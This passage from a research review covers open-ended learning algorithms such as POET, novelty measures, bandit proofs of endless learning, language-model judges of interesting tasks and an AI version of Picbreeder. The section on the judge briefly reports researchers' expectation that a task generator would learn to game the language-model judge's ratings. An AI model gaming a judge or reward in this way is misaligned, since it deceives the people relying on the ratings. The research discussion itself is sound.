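How strict to make the criterion is a separate problem. Soros and Stanley expect uninteresting results if it is too easy to meet and too narrow a search if it is too hard. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, treat the criterion as a way to control the speed of evolution and remark that researchers know little about how to use such controls.

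In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), Brant and Stanley applied the idea to tasks as well as agents. They evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that navigate them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Without an archive or a measure of behaviour, a single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and networks that could solve them.

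In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out a drawback of the rule for mazes. If a new maze is slightly too hard for every network, the algorithm deletes it, even if one of them could solve it after some training. The frontier criterion would keep the maze because no network can solve it yet but one could learn to.

### How POET works

POET keeps the pass mark but also trains its agents. Each agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. An environment counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points. A run begins with flat ground and an untrained agent, and then repeats these steps:

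1. Mutate environments. If an agent scores at least 200, its environment can have "children" with slightly different obstacles, such as stumps 0.2 units higher or gaps 0.4 units wider. POET makes up to 512 children at a time.
2. Discard the children that are too hard or too easy. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent, and POET keeps the child only if this agent scores between 50 and 300.
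3. Rank the remaining children by novelty, which is their average distance from the five most similar environments, past or present. Starting with the most novel, POET tries the other agents on each child, keeps the best one, and admits the child if it still passes the test in step 2.
4. Train every agent in its own environment. The algorithm tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network towards the copies that scored well.
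5. Transfer agents. At regular intervals, POET tries each agent in all the other environments, both as it is and after one step of training. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

When there are too many environments, the oldest ones retire to an archive.

The test in step 2 is a rough substitute for the frontier criterion. A score of 50 shows that an agent can make some progress, but not that it can learn the rest. The upper limit also admits some environments that are already solved, since an agent that reaches the end with 280 points has met POET's own standard for solving one.

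Transfer mattered a great deal in POET. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a child environment with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. At iteration 1,175, the upright walker transferred back to the flat ground and replaced the croucher. It eventually scored 349, while the croucher reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no environments in its hardest category, "extremely challenging".

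The researchers also tried to solve some of POET's environments without POET. Training a new agent directly on three of them gave best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the agents learned to stop in front of an obstacle rather than risk a fall. A curriculum that gradually raised the obstacles from flat ground to the target often worked for the easiest category but failed on the harder ones. These comparisons favour POET somewhat, since the researchers chose targets that POET had already solved. The curriculum also received only as much computation as POET had used on the target and its line of ancestors, which is less than a whole run uses. Still, the comparisons are good evidence that training aimed straight at a hard task, even in gradual steps, can fail where a detour through other tasks succeeds.

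### Comparing tasks by how they rank the agents

The novelty ranking in the original POET had the same weakness as novelty search because it compared terrain settings that the designers had chosen by hand, such as stump height, gap width and roughness. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this comparison with a measure that uses no information about the terrain.

Their example is an agent that walks with one leg raised. It wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but it can step over high stumps, so it ranks first where there are many of them. If an environment puts the agents in a new order, they argue, it probably poses a new kind of challenge. The measure has four steps:

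1. Test every agent, current or archived, in the environment.
2. Clip the scores to a fixed range, so that differences between two hopeless agents or two fully competent ones don't count.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, and scale the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Calculate the distance between this list of ranks and the list for each known environment. The average distance to the five nearest is the environment's novelty.

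Three invented agents and three mazes show how this works. The follower keeps one hand on the wall, the wanderer turns at random, and the homing agent heads towards the goal whenever it can. The first maze is a winding corridor with two dead ends. The second, the comb, is a long hall with ten short side passages, one of which contains the goal. The third is the ring. Suppose the agents get these scores out of 100, clipped to between 10 and 90, with the scaled ranks in brackets:

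| Agent | Corridor | Comb | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follower | 80 (0.5) | 70 (0.5) | 10 (−0.5) |
| Wanderer | 50 (0) | 40 (0) | 40 (0) |
| Homing agent | 20 (−0.5) | 30 (−0.5) | 60 (0.5) |

The corridor and the comb look nothing alike, but the agents rank in the same order on both, so the distance between the two mazes is zero. The ring reverses that order, so its distance from the corridor is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, the largest possible with three agents. If the generator already has the corridor and can add one more maze, it should add the ring.

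Comparing walls could give the opposite answer. If the comb differed from the corridor in 40 cells and the ring differed in only 15, the comb would seem more novel, even though the follower already does well in it.

### Counting new environments that agents later solve

Wang and colleagues also wanted to measure whether a run was still producing anything new. Their count, ANNECS, stands for the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

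- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent from the run so far, including the archived ones.
- Some agent in the run eventually solves it.

The count comes close to applying the frontier criterion to the whole group of agents, with learnability confirmed afterwards by a solution. It doesn't use the ranking measure, despite the word "novel" in its name. A corridor that grows by one cell at a time would soon stop adding to the count, because each new version would be too easy for an earlier agent. The archived agents also prevent a task from counting again just because the current agents have forgotten how to do it.

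Wang and colleagues compared the two versions of POET over 60,000 iterations, using the median of five runs. A run of this length took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The two curves were similar at first, but the original version's flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's kept climbing in an almost straight line, slightly less steeply after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this slowdown to harder environments, which take longer to solve before they can be used to generate new ones. They still expect the curve to flatten eventually, because the world consists only of obstacle courses and there is a limit to what a walker can physically cross.

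Besides the ranking measure, the enhanced version had a stricter rule for transfers and drew its terrain with small evolving neural networks that can produce almost any shape of ground. The curves therefore don't show how much the ranking measure contributed. Wang and colleagues attribute the original version's plateau mainly to its limited set of obstacles. When they tested the ranking measure separately, on those obstacles, it produced environments as diverse and difficult as the hand-designed measure did, but needed 82 percent more computation. Its advantage is that it also works on the new terrain, for which there was no obvious hand-designed measure.

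*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) is too generous in treating a rising count as a sign that an algorithm is "continually producing novel and interesting environments". Suppose the agents in the 30-fork mazes can only memorize routes, and earn some points for each fork they pass. A maze that shares its first 15 turns with an old one would be neither too easy nor too hard, and some agent could learn it. With a billion such mazes, the count could climb for years even if no agent ever learned to follow a wall.

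Enhanced POET is a milder case. Wang and colleagues tested each agent on the first 80 environments that one run created and solved. The agents were specialists. None could solve most of the 80, and they had limited success even in environments older than their own. The count therefore shows that the group can do more, but not that any single agent has become more capable.

### What the ranking misses

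A ranking depends on which agents are in the group. Suppose a fourth agent joins the toy example, a sprinter that runs straight ahead and glances into every opening. It scores 85 in the comb, the best of the four, and 15 in the corridor, the worst. The distance between these two mazes rises from zero to about 1.15, although neither maze has changed. A small group also produces few distinct rankings. Leaving out ties, three agents can finish in only six orders, so a seventh maze would have to repeat one.

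The measure can also miss a new skill. If the corridor gets a slippery floor, the scores might fall from 80, 50 and 20 to 60, 35 and 15. All three agents now have something to learn, and if they can learn it, the slippery corridor is on their frontier. But the agents' order hasn't changed, so the distance between the slippery corridor and the original is zero. Conversely, luck can swap the places of two agents that are about equally good. In a group of three, one swap between neighbours produces a distance of 0.71, half the maximum, even if nothing about the task is new.

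The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. To compare two environments, POET needs the scores of the same agents in both. With 200 environments and 200 agents, this means 40,000 combinations, and the scores of agents that are still training go out of date. POET already has some of the scores, because it tries its current agents in each other's environments when it looks for transfers. A method that trains a single agent would have to create and test a group of agents just to measure novelty.

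### Comparing a task with one agent's experience

Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that a ranking takes a lot of computation, needs a group of agents, and ignores what an agent has already experienced. They also discuss an earlier alternative, DIPLR, which compares an agent's path through a new level with its paths through stored levels. DIPLR needs only one agent, but comparing every pair of levels becomes computationally demanding, and the method ignores experience from levels no longer stored.

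Their own method, CENIE, records the situations the agent has recently been in and what it did in each. It fits a statistical model to these records, then lets the agent try a new level and calculates how unusual each step is:

novelty = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*(*x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ)],

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the steps and *p* is their likelihood under the model. If every step has a likelihood of 0.1, the level scores 2.3, and if every step has a likelihood of 0.001, it scores 6.9. CENIE then chooses training levels using a weighted sum of two probabilities, one based on novelty and the other on estimated regret.

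Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to two methods that choose levels by estimated regret: a version of Prioritized Level Replay, which draws its levels at random, and ACCEL, which makes small edits to levels it has already selected. On mazes of 51 by 51 cells, much larger than those in training, the Prioritized Level Replay version's success rate rose from under 10 percent to nearly 50 percent with CENIE. ACCEL did about equally well with and without CENIE on these mazes. On POET's two-legged walker, ACCEL with CENIE did better than plain ACCEL on five of six test courses and equally well on the sixth. ACCEL with CENIE also gradually introduced harder levels, while plain ACCEL mostly stayed with easy and moderate ones. Each comparison used five runs.

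CENIE would probably rate the slippery floor as novel, since sliding puts the agent in unfamiliar situations. But an unfamiliar situation doesn't always require a new skill. If the agent can see colours, a familiar maze with repainted walls might also get a high novelty score, even though the agent can still solve it. Regret on that maze would be close to zero, but because CENIE adds the novelty and regret probabilities instead of requiring both to be high, it could still choose the maze for training.

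## Can it be proved that learning at a moving frontier never runs out?

The count of newly created and solved environments was still climbing when the Enhanced POET runs ended, but no experiment can show that learning will continue forever. In June 2026, Zhu, Van Roy and Wanqiao Xu published a proof that it can, at least in a problem simple enough to analyse. They constructed a problem with an endless supply of useful facts and proved that an agent can keep learning them at a steady rate if it gradually widens the range of facts it tries to learn.

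Hughes and colleagues required artifacts to stay novel and learnable, but even a random walk can meet that requirement without making anyone more capable. Zhu and Van Roy instead ask whether an agent can keep earning more reward, and whether it needs ever more information about its environment to do so.

### Bandits and information

Their proof concerns bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers. Each lever pays out at random, at an average rate that the gambler can discover only by pulling it. A website choosing between banner ads has the same problem, with ads as levers and clicks as payouts. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machine, unlike a step in a maze, which changes where the agent can go next.

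Suppose lever A has paid out 600 times in 1,000 pulls, lever B 400 times in 1,000, and lever C twice in five. Lever A is the best bet for the next pull, but C might be better in the long run. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws a random payout rate for each lever from the range the evidence leaves plausible, then pulls the lever with the highest draw. It would pull A about 82 percent of the time, C about 18 percent, and B almost never. If C is worse, a few more pulls will reveal this and the method will then rarely pull C.

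The proof also needs a measure of how much an agent knows, and it uses mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one thing by observing another. Suppose exactly one of eight levers pays out, and each is equally likely to be that lever. If an agent always pulls the right lever, anyone watching can tell which one pays out, and the mutual information between the agent's choice and the paying lever is log 8, or 2.08 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the agent pulls levers at random, watching it tells you nothing about which lever pays out, so the mutual information is zero.

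### The bit-equivalent

Zhu and Van Roy define the bit-equivalent of a reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn that reward on average. In symbols,

B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average,

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the agent's action, and I for mutual information. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the agent may only be able to approach.) If the winning lever among the eight pays 1, an average reward of 1/8 needs no information, because guessing earns that much. A reward of 1/2 needs 0.41 nats and a reward of 1 needs the full 2.08.

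The test converts an agent's expected reward in each of T rounds into its bit-equivalent and averages the results. A problem is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. Information counts only if it raises the reward, so an agent that memorized the positions of a random walk would get no credit unless they helped it earn more.

### Why familiar problems fail the test

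Learning runs out on a machine with finitely many levers. Picking one lever out of 1,000 conveys at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, of information, however long the agent plays.

An infinite number of levers helps little if their payouts are independent. After T pulls the agent has tried at most T levers, and it can't have earned more on any pull than the best of those levers pays. Identifying one lever out of T takes at most log T nats. That limit is 13.8 nats after a million pulls, and doubling the pulls raises it by only 0.69.

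This holds even if payouts have no upper limit. If the levers' average payouts follow a bell curve, the best of a million levers will typically pay about 4.9 standard deviations more than the mean, and the best of a billion about 6.1. The agent can go on finding better levers forever, but more and more slowly. Such slow progress would meet Sigaud and colleagues' definition, but it fails the test Zhu and Van Roy propose.

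Pulling one lever can also teach the agent about the others. In a linear bandit, every payout is a weighted sum of the same few unknown numbers, so each pull gives information about all the levers. The agent learns faster at first, but it only refines its estimates of those few numbers. If there are ten numbers, and each number and the payout noise have a variance of 1, the bound is about 35 nats after a thousand pulls and about 70 after a million.

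### An endless row of switches

The problem that passes, which Zhu and Van Roy call the insatiable linear bandit, can be pictured as an endless row of switches. Each switch has a fixed hidden value, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean −1 and variance 1. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus random noise.

Turning on an unknown switch therefore costs 1 on average. But about 16 percent of switches have a positive value, and an agent that knows a switch's value can leave it off unless it is one of these. The average value of a known switch is

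E[max(θᵢ, 0)] = 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083,

where 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1 and 0.159 is the area beyond it. If one test is enough to learn a switch's value, the test pays for itself after about 12 rounds.

Without noise, a simple strategy works. The agent tests one new switch per round and leaves on every switch that has proved positive. On average, it loses 1 in the first round, breaks even around the 13th, and earns about 82 per round after a thousand rounds. That amount keeps rising by 0.083 every round.

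Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward in this problem requires at least 2 nats of information. So if rewards grow in proportion to time, the bit-equivalent does too. The figures below are averages over all rounds so far.

| Problem | Bit-equivalent after 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 levers | at most 6.9 nats | at most 6.9 nats |
| Endless independent levers | at most 6.9 | at most 13.8 |
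| Linear bandit with ten unknown numbers | at most 35 | at most 70 |
| Endless switches, without noise | at least 81 | at least 83,000 |

With the endless levers, an agent can pull only one at a time, so when it finds a better lever, it abandons the old one, and what it knew about the old one stops being useful. By contrast, the effects of switches add up, so the agent goes on using everything it has learned.

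### How much to explore

Noise makes the problem harder because the agent sees only a noisy total and can't read off the value of each switch. Ordinary Thompson sampling fails here. It would draw a plausible value for every switch in the row and turn on those with positive draws. An untested switch gets a positive draw 16 percent of the time, so the agent would have to turn on infinitely many switches, which isn't allowed. If the method were restricted to the first 1,000 switches, the agent would turn on about 159 untested switches in the first round and lose about 159. With a million switches, it would lose about 159,000.

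An agent that never looks beyond the first ten switches avoids this problem, but it has only 2¹⁰ possible actions, so its bit-equivalent can't exceed 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats. Even with perfect knowledge, it would earn only 0.83 per round on average. Any other fixed limit on the number of switches also imposes a ceiling, at a different value.

In *truncated Thompson sampling*, the agent applies Thompson sampling to the first *m* switches, ignores the rest, and increases *m* over time. In the proof, play proceeds in stages of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In a stage of *n* rounds, the agent considers the first α*n* switches, where α is a small constant.

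In a long stage, if α is small enough, the reward available to the agent exceeds what it loses by not yet knowing the switches. With perfect knowledge, it would receive a reward of 0.083 × α*n* per round, or 0.083 × α*n*² over the stage. The largest part of the loss is at most roughly proportional to α²*n*², so halving α halves the available reward but cuts the bound on this loss to about a quarter. Each stage is twice as long as the one before and covers twice as many switches, so it yields about four times as much reward. Reward per round then grows in proportion to time.

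*Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026), by Zhu, John Duchi and Van Roy, gives the bound on the loss. The bound separates the one-time loss due to initial ignorance from the loss that accumulates over a long run, whereas earlier bounds multiplied the two.

The guaranteed pace is extremely slow. The constants in the proof require α to be below about 1/18,000, so a stage of 18,000 rounds would add roughly one switch. This probably reflects the proof's loose approximations more than the problem's real difficulty, since the noise-free strategy achieves one switch per round. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can achieve growth faster than proportional to time, because each round returns only one number.

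Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) present a forerunner of the moving-target idea in *Exploration Unbound*. They imagine a student who guesses the digits of π for money, and analyse a similar game with a secret, endless sequence of whole numbers. In one version, a player who tries to name the first *k* numbers wins 2ᵏ if all are correct and loses 2ᵏ⁻¹ otherwise. A player who knows nine numbers can collect 512 every round. Trying for a tenth has a one-in-four chance of winning 1,024 and otherwise loses 512, for an average loss of 128, but a success doubles the income from every later round.

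Arumugam and colleagues prove that an optimal player neither explores all the time nor stops exploring for good. They conjecture that over a long game the best policy in this version explores about half the time. They also ran a small experiment on the first two digits of π. Thompson sampling, which guessed both digits together, needed up to 90 rounds, while a method that aimed for one digit at a time needed at most 20.

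### What the bit-equivalent gets wrong

The number game has a bit-equivalent of zero, although it looks like a good model of learning at a frontier, since each new number is within reach only after the player has learned the ones before it. To earn about 1,000 per round, a player could know the first ten numbers, which takes 22.5 nats. But a player who knew 20 numbers on one occasion in a thousand, and otherwise took the guaranteed payment of 1 for naming none, would earn slightly more on average with only 0.045 nats. Knowing 30 numbers one time in a million takes 0.00007. The prizes grow so fast that rarely knowing a long sequence earns as much on average as always knowing a short one, so the information needed for any given average reward shrinks towards zero as the sequences get longer and rarer. By the formal definition the game is therefore not open-ended, although a player can keep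 learning and earning more forever. The switches avoid this problem because their rewards grow only in proportion to the number of switches known.

The measure can also be too generous. Zhu and Van Roy show that the switches remain open-ended if a formula maps the total payout into the range from 0 to 1. Without noise, the agent that tests one switch per round then earns at least 0.987 on average after 100 rounds and at least 0.99996 after 200. It can gain almost nothing after that, but getting still closer to 1 requires ever more information, so the bit-equivalent keeps growing. The difference between one failure in a thousand and one in a million matters a great deal in aviation, but nobody would notice it in most tasks. Hughes and colleagues' definition has a similar weakness, since a system can meet it with surprises that grow by ever smaller amounts.

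A further limit is that mutual information counts only facts that the agent doesn't know at the start. An agent that knows the rules of Go has nothing left to learn in this sense, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard information theory therefore seems to imply that AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules alone, learned little or nothing. The bit-equivalent has the same problem. An agent that proved one theorem after another from known axioms would score zero, however useful the theorems were.

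Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, "epiplexity", which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A simple estimate is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Epiplexity includes structure that the observer has to work out, but unlike the bit-equivalent it doesn't measure whether that structure helps with any particular task. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured the epiplexity of problems that language models wrote for themselves over nine rounds of training. It fluctuated substantially, with no steady trend.

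### How far the proof supports the frontier criterion

The proof supports the basic idea behind the frontier criterion. In this problem, exploring everything at once is disastrous, any fixed set of switches eventually leaves nothing more to learn, and a target that expands slowly enough for the agent to keep up lets it continue learning. The proof doesn't show that a moving target is the only way to do this. Zhu and Van Roy think that other algorithms, which favour uncertain options by a carefully tuned amount, might also succeed.

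However, the proof doesn't involve measuring the agent's frontier. The number of switches rises with time, on a schedule the designers worked out from the known distribution of values, so the target would move on even if the agent learned more slowly than expected. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that having to supply the sequence of targets may make the method fragile in practice, and one of their goals for future work is an agent that doesn't need such choices. Faro and colleagues come closer to this, since the model's own results determine which puzzle settings their generator keeps and alters. But their evidence comes from training runs, which don't guarantee that learning will continue.

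The switches are also much easier to learn than most tasks. The millionth is no harder to test than the first, and the agent could learn them in any order. The same procedure works for every switch, so the agent never needs a new skill. In the mazes with 30 forks, an agent had nothing more to learn once it could follow a wall. The switches have no such shortcut, but only because their values are independent, so knowing a million of them doesn't help to predict the next. The proof therefore shows that useful facts need never run out. It doesn't show whether the same is true of new kinds of ability, and the definition so far covers only bandits, where actions have no lasting effect on the environment.

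*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) studies tasks in which one step builds on another. A model starts out competent at short blocks of reasoning and has to learn to produce chains of a given length. If it got each of 20 blocks right half the time, independently, it would complete the whole chain about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. The algorithm has the model master short chains and combine them into longer ones, with a verifier checking the final answers. The paper proves that the extra work needed to get started then depends on how well the model handles short blocks, rather than on its tiny chance of completing a full chain. This is strong theoretical support for working at the frontier, but the length is fixed in advance, so the curriculum ends when the model reaches it.

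Endless learning also requires unlimited memory. An agent with a memory of *b* bits can't make a choice that reveals more than *b* bits about its environment, so its bit-equivalent eventually stops growing, even with infinitely many switches left to test. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar condition in a position paper by Tom Schaul, who argues that an agent in a closed system could master any capability if it had enough capacity, broad enough experience, and feedback that was informative and matched the goal. The survey also reports Hector Zenil's argument that language models can't improve without limit by training on their own output unless they also build symbolic models or keep receiving information from outside. The switches meet this last condition by design, because every round brings a new measurement.

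The agent can also use those measurements to judge whether a switch is worth keeping. Judging changes is harder for a system that rewrites its own program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, without limits on the programs and proposed changes, no checking procedure that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Improvement need not stop, since a cautious checker could miss some improvements and still accept infinitely many others. With a limited test and a finite list of proposals, a checker can find every change that raises the test score, but the paper also proves that a series of such changes can lower true performance.

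## Are tasks at the frontier worth learning?

Suppose a generator gives a good maze agent the task of turning on the spot exactly 37 times before it touches the goal. The agent can't do this yet but could learn to with practice, so the task lies on its capability frontier and counts as novel. The next task can be 38 turns, or 37 turns and a step backwards. An agent that learned to count would soon master most of these tasks, but one that learned each number separately could keep learning new skills that nobody wants forever.

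The main objection to the frontier criterion is that countless tasks are learnable now but pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways. Zhu and Van Roy's endless switches avoid this problem because only useful switches raise the total reward. But when a generator makes up separate tasks, each has its own reward, and an agent can earn as much for 38 turns as for getting through the ring maze.

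### A language model as the judge

To solve this, Zhang and colleagues ask a language model which tasks are interesting. People write a lot about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing should have learned some of their judgement.

OMNI estimates the agent's learning progress on each task and favours the tasks where it is high. A language model, given a description of the environment and a list of what the agent already does well, then predicts which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of every "boring" task by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all showed equal progress, the interesting ones would get 99.4 percent of the practice instead of 14 percent.

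The researchers tested this with GPT-3 and GPT-4 in three simulated worlds:

- **Crafter** is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed.
- **BabyAI** is a grid of small rooms with 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions such as going to an object and then opening a door.
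- **AI2-THOR** is a realistic kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had done them.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20 percent in the first two worlds, or 60 percent in the kitchen.

| | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
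| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI steered its agents away from boring tasks, yet they learned more of those tasks than agents that relied on learning progress alone. An agent that gets good at collecting wood can probably also collect five pieces, so practising the variations separately wasted time.

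The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The two comparison methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, while GPT-4 could propose easier ones. The researchers also tested each method only on tasks it had sampled. Some of OMNI's lead therefore comes from choosing tasks of suitable difficulty rather than interesting ones.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model in Crafter and BabyAI with an oracle built to identify the interesting tasks, the results hardly changed. But the test was easy, because the boring tasks in Crafter were numerical repeats. In further experiments, they were combinations of interesting tasks or rewordings of them, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The experiments show that a language model can recognize redundancy, which answers much of the objection. They provide less evidence about whether it can tell which of two really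 different tasks is more worth learning.

### Writing the environment as well

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let language models write the environments too. Their system repeats these steps:

1. A language model gets a sample of similar tasks from an archive, including some that agents failed to learn, and proposes a new task in words.
2. A language model writes the task as a Python program, including the objects, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. It gets up to five chances to fix code that doesn't run.
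3. A second check for interest compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and may discard it.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from a copy of the agent that learned the most similar earlier task.
5. Another piece of generated code checks whether the agent succeeded. If not, the model can change the task or its reward and try again. After repeated failures, the task goes into the archive as failed.

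In one run with a simulated robot, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected one. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined the two in a new task, which the robot also learned. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the box out of later platform tasks.

The researchers also ran 200 iterations without training any agents, assuming that every task could be learned. The system started from three descriptions and went on to propose tasks with moving targets, levers and deliveries. This run shows how varied its proposals are, but not whether an agent could learn them.

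Faldor and colleagues measured progress by extending ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new environments that agents later solve. Their version counted a task only if a language model also rated it as interesting compared with earlier ones. The count rose throughout the runs, and much faster than in versions without the archive or without the checks for interest. This comparison is partly circular, because a system that uses a language model to select interesting tasks should do well when a language model scores them. The full system's tasks were also more widely spread on a separate measure of their descriptions and code, which is better evidence that the checks increased variety.

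The success checks are another weak point. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with them only 72.7 percent of the time. Each agent also specialized in one task, so the runs don't show that any single agent became more capable overall.

### What the judge captures and what it misses

Both systems bring back the subjective judge that the frontier criterion was meant to replace. The best argument for this is that the alternatives are formulas, and a system that optimizes a formula tends to satisfy it in ways nobody intended. For example, *OpenSIR* (2025) has a model write its own mathematics problems and scores them on a suitable success rate, the length of the solutions, and distance in meaning from earlier problems. A long, tedious calculation on an unusual subject could score well on all three.

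Taste may also be less arbitrary than it sounds. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) finds that judgements of what is interesting in mathematics are largely shared. The remaining differences are between individual authors and ways of working rather than between subfields. If this holds outside mathematics, a model of human interest would reflect more than the opinion of whoever built it.

However, the same work notes that a language model may rate a theorem highly because its training data shows that the theorem became well known. The model's accuracy on old theorems would then overstate how well it can judge new ones, which is what an open-ended system needs it to do.

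Even a perfect copy of human taste could be the wrong guide for an artificial learner. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects that OMNI in effect picks what a person would want to learn next, although the learner's architecture and knowledge differ from a person's. What helps a person progress may not help the program, and a system that follows human interest might neglect areas that human intuition has never covered.

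Zhang and colleagues also expect that a generator trained to produce tasks their judge rates as interesting would eventually game the judge, whose ratings would then no longer be a good guide to what is interesting. They propose regularly updating the judge with human ratings. This would correct some errors, but people would have to keep supplying ratings, and any blind spots the raters share would remain.

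### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that researchers at the University of Central Florida opened in August 2007, is the standard example of open-ended search guided by human taste. Nobody set an overall goal for the search. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the ones they liked. The site bred a new set from these with small random changes, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish an image at any point, and anyone else could continue from it, which the site called branching.

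A small neural network drew each image by taking the position of each point and its distance from the centre, and returning the brightness there. The first networks were simple and drew little more than smooth gradients, but mutations could add parts, so later networks could draw more detail.

In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report that after three years users had published over 7,500 images on the site, including recognizable faces, animals and landscapes. Users had branched 88 percent of these from other images. The median session lasted only 11 generations, but the average image had about 151 generations of ancestors, contributed by a succession of users. Most visitors only viewed images, and the ten most productive users had published over half of the top-rated ones.

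### Language models take the users' place

In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site and replaced its users with vision-language models, which interpret both images and text. They mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent looked at 100 images from the shared archive, chose one to build on or started from scratch, bred images for 20 generations and published one with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each setting six times.

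They compared the archives on four measures:

- **Recall:** how closely the best-matching image in the archive fits each of 1,824 names of common objects, according to a model that compares pictures with words.
- **Visual coverage:** how widely the images are spread in a model's internal representation.
- **Semantic coverage:** how widely the images' captions, also written by a model, are spread in meaning.
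- **Tree balance:** how evenly the family tree branches. It is low if most images descend from a few favourites.

| Who chose the images | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| AI, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| AI, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
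| AI, no memory of earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| AI, memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| AI, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the standard setting, agents that remembered one earlier step produced recognizable objects almost as well as people did. But their archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone, and were hardly more varied than archives produced by random choice. The agents also kept branching from the same images.

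The ancestors of two similar car images illustrate the difference. The human line went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The AI line began with an image titled "Chrome Bird" and went through "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Hood Ornament" to a series of chrome cars.

Earle and colleagues then tested three traits that people might have and the agents might lack, including whim and memory. To test whim, they made a quarter of the agents' selections random, which increased variety without making the images less recognizable. Larger shares of random selections made the images blurrier. Agents with no memory published duplicates, but agents that remembered ten steps did even worse on recall and visual coverage.

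Several of the runs with ten steps of memory filled up with near-photographic images of soda can lids. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the researchers' interactive page, shows the top-rated list from one of these runs, where every image is a can lid with an average rating of 5.00. The raters had no memory of making the lids, but they were copies of the model that made them and apparently shared its bias toward them. Nobody had trained the agents to get high ratings, so a judge can fail this way even without deliberate optimization.

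The third ingredient was diversity. The researchers added it without writing new models, by giving each session one of up to 1,000 short personality descriptions, such as a liking for images that evoke campfire smoke. With ten personalities, agents tended to keep to separate regions of the archive, and one looking for the colour of terracotta published a large set of nearly identical red squares. With 1,000, semantic coverage slightly exceeded the human figure. However, 10 to 20 percent of the images in these archives were dense patterns that people couldn't interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that the models misread these images much as they misread adversarial images, so the high score partly reflects the models' mistakes.

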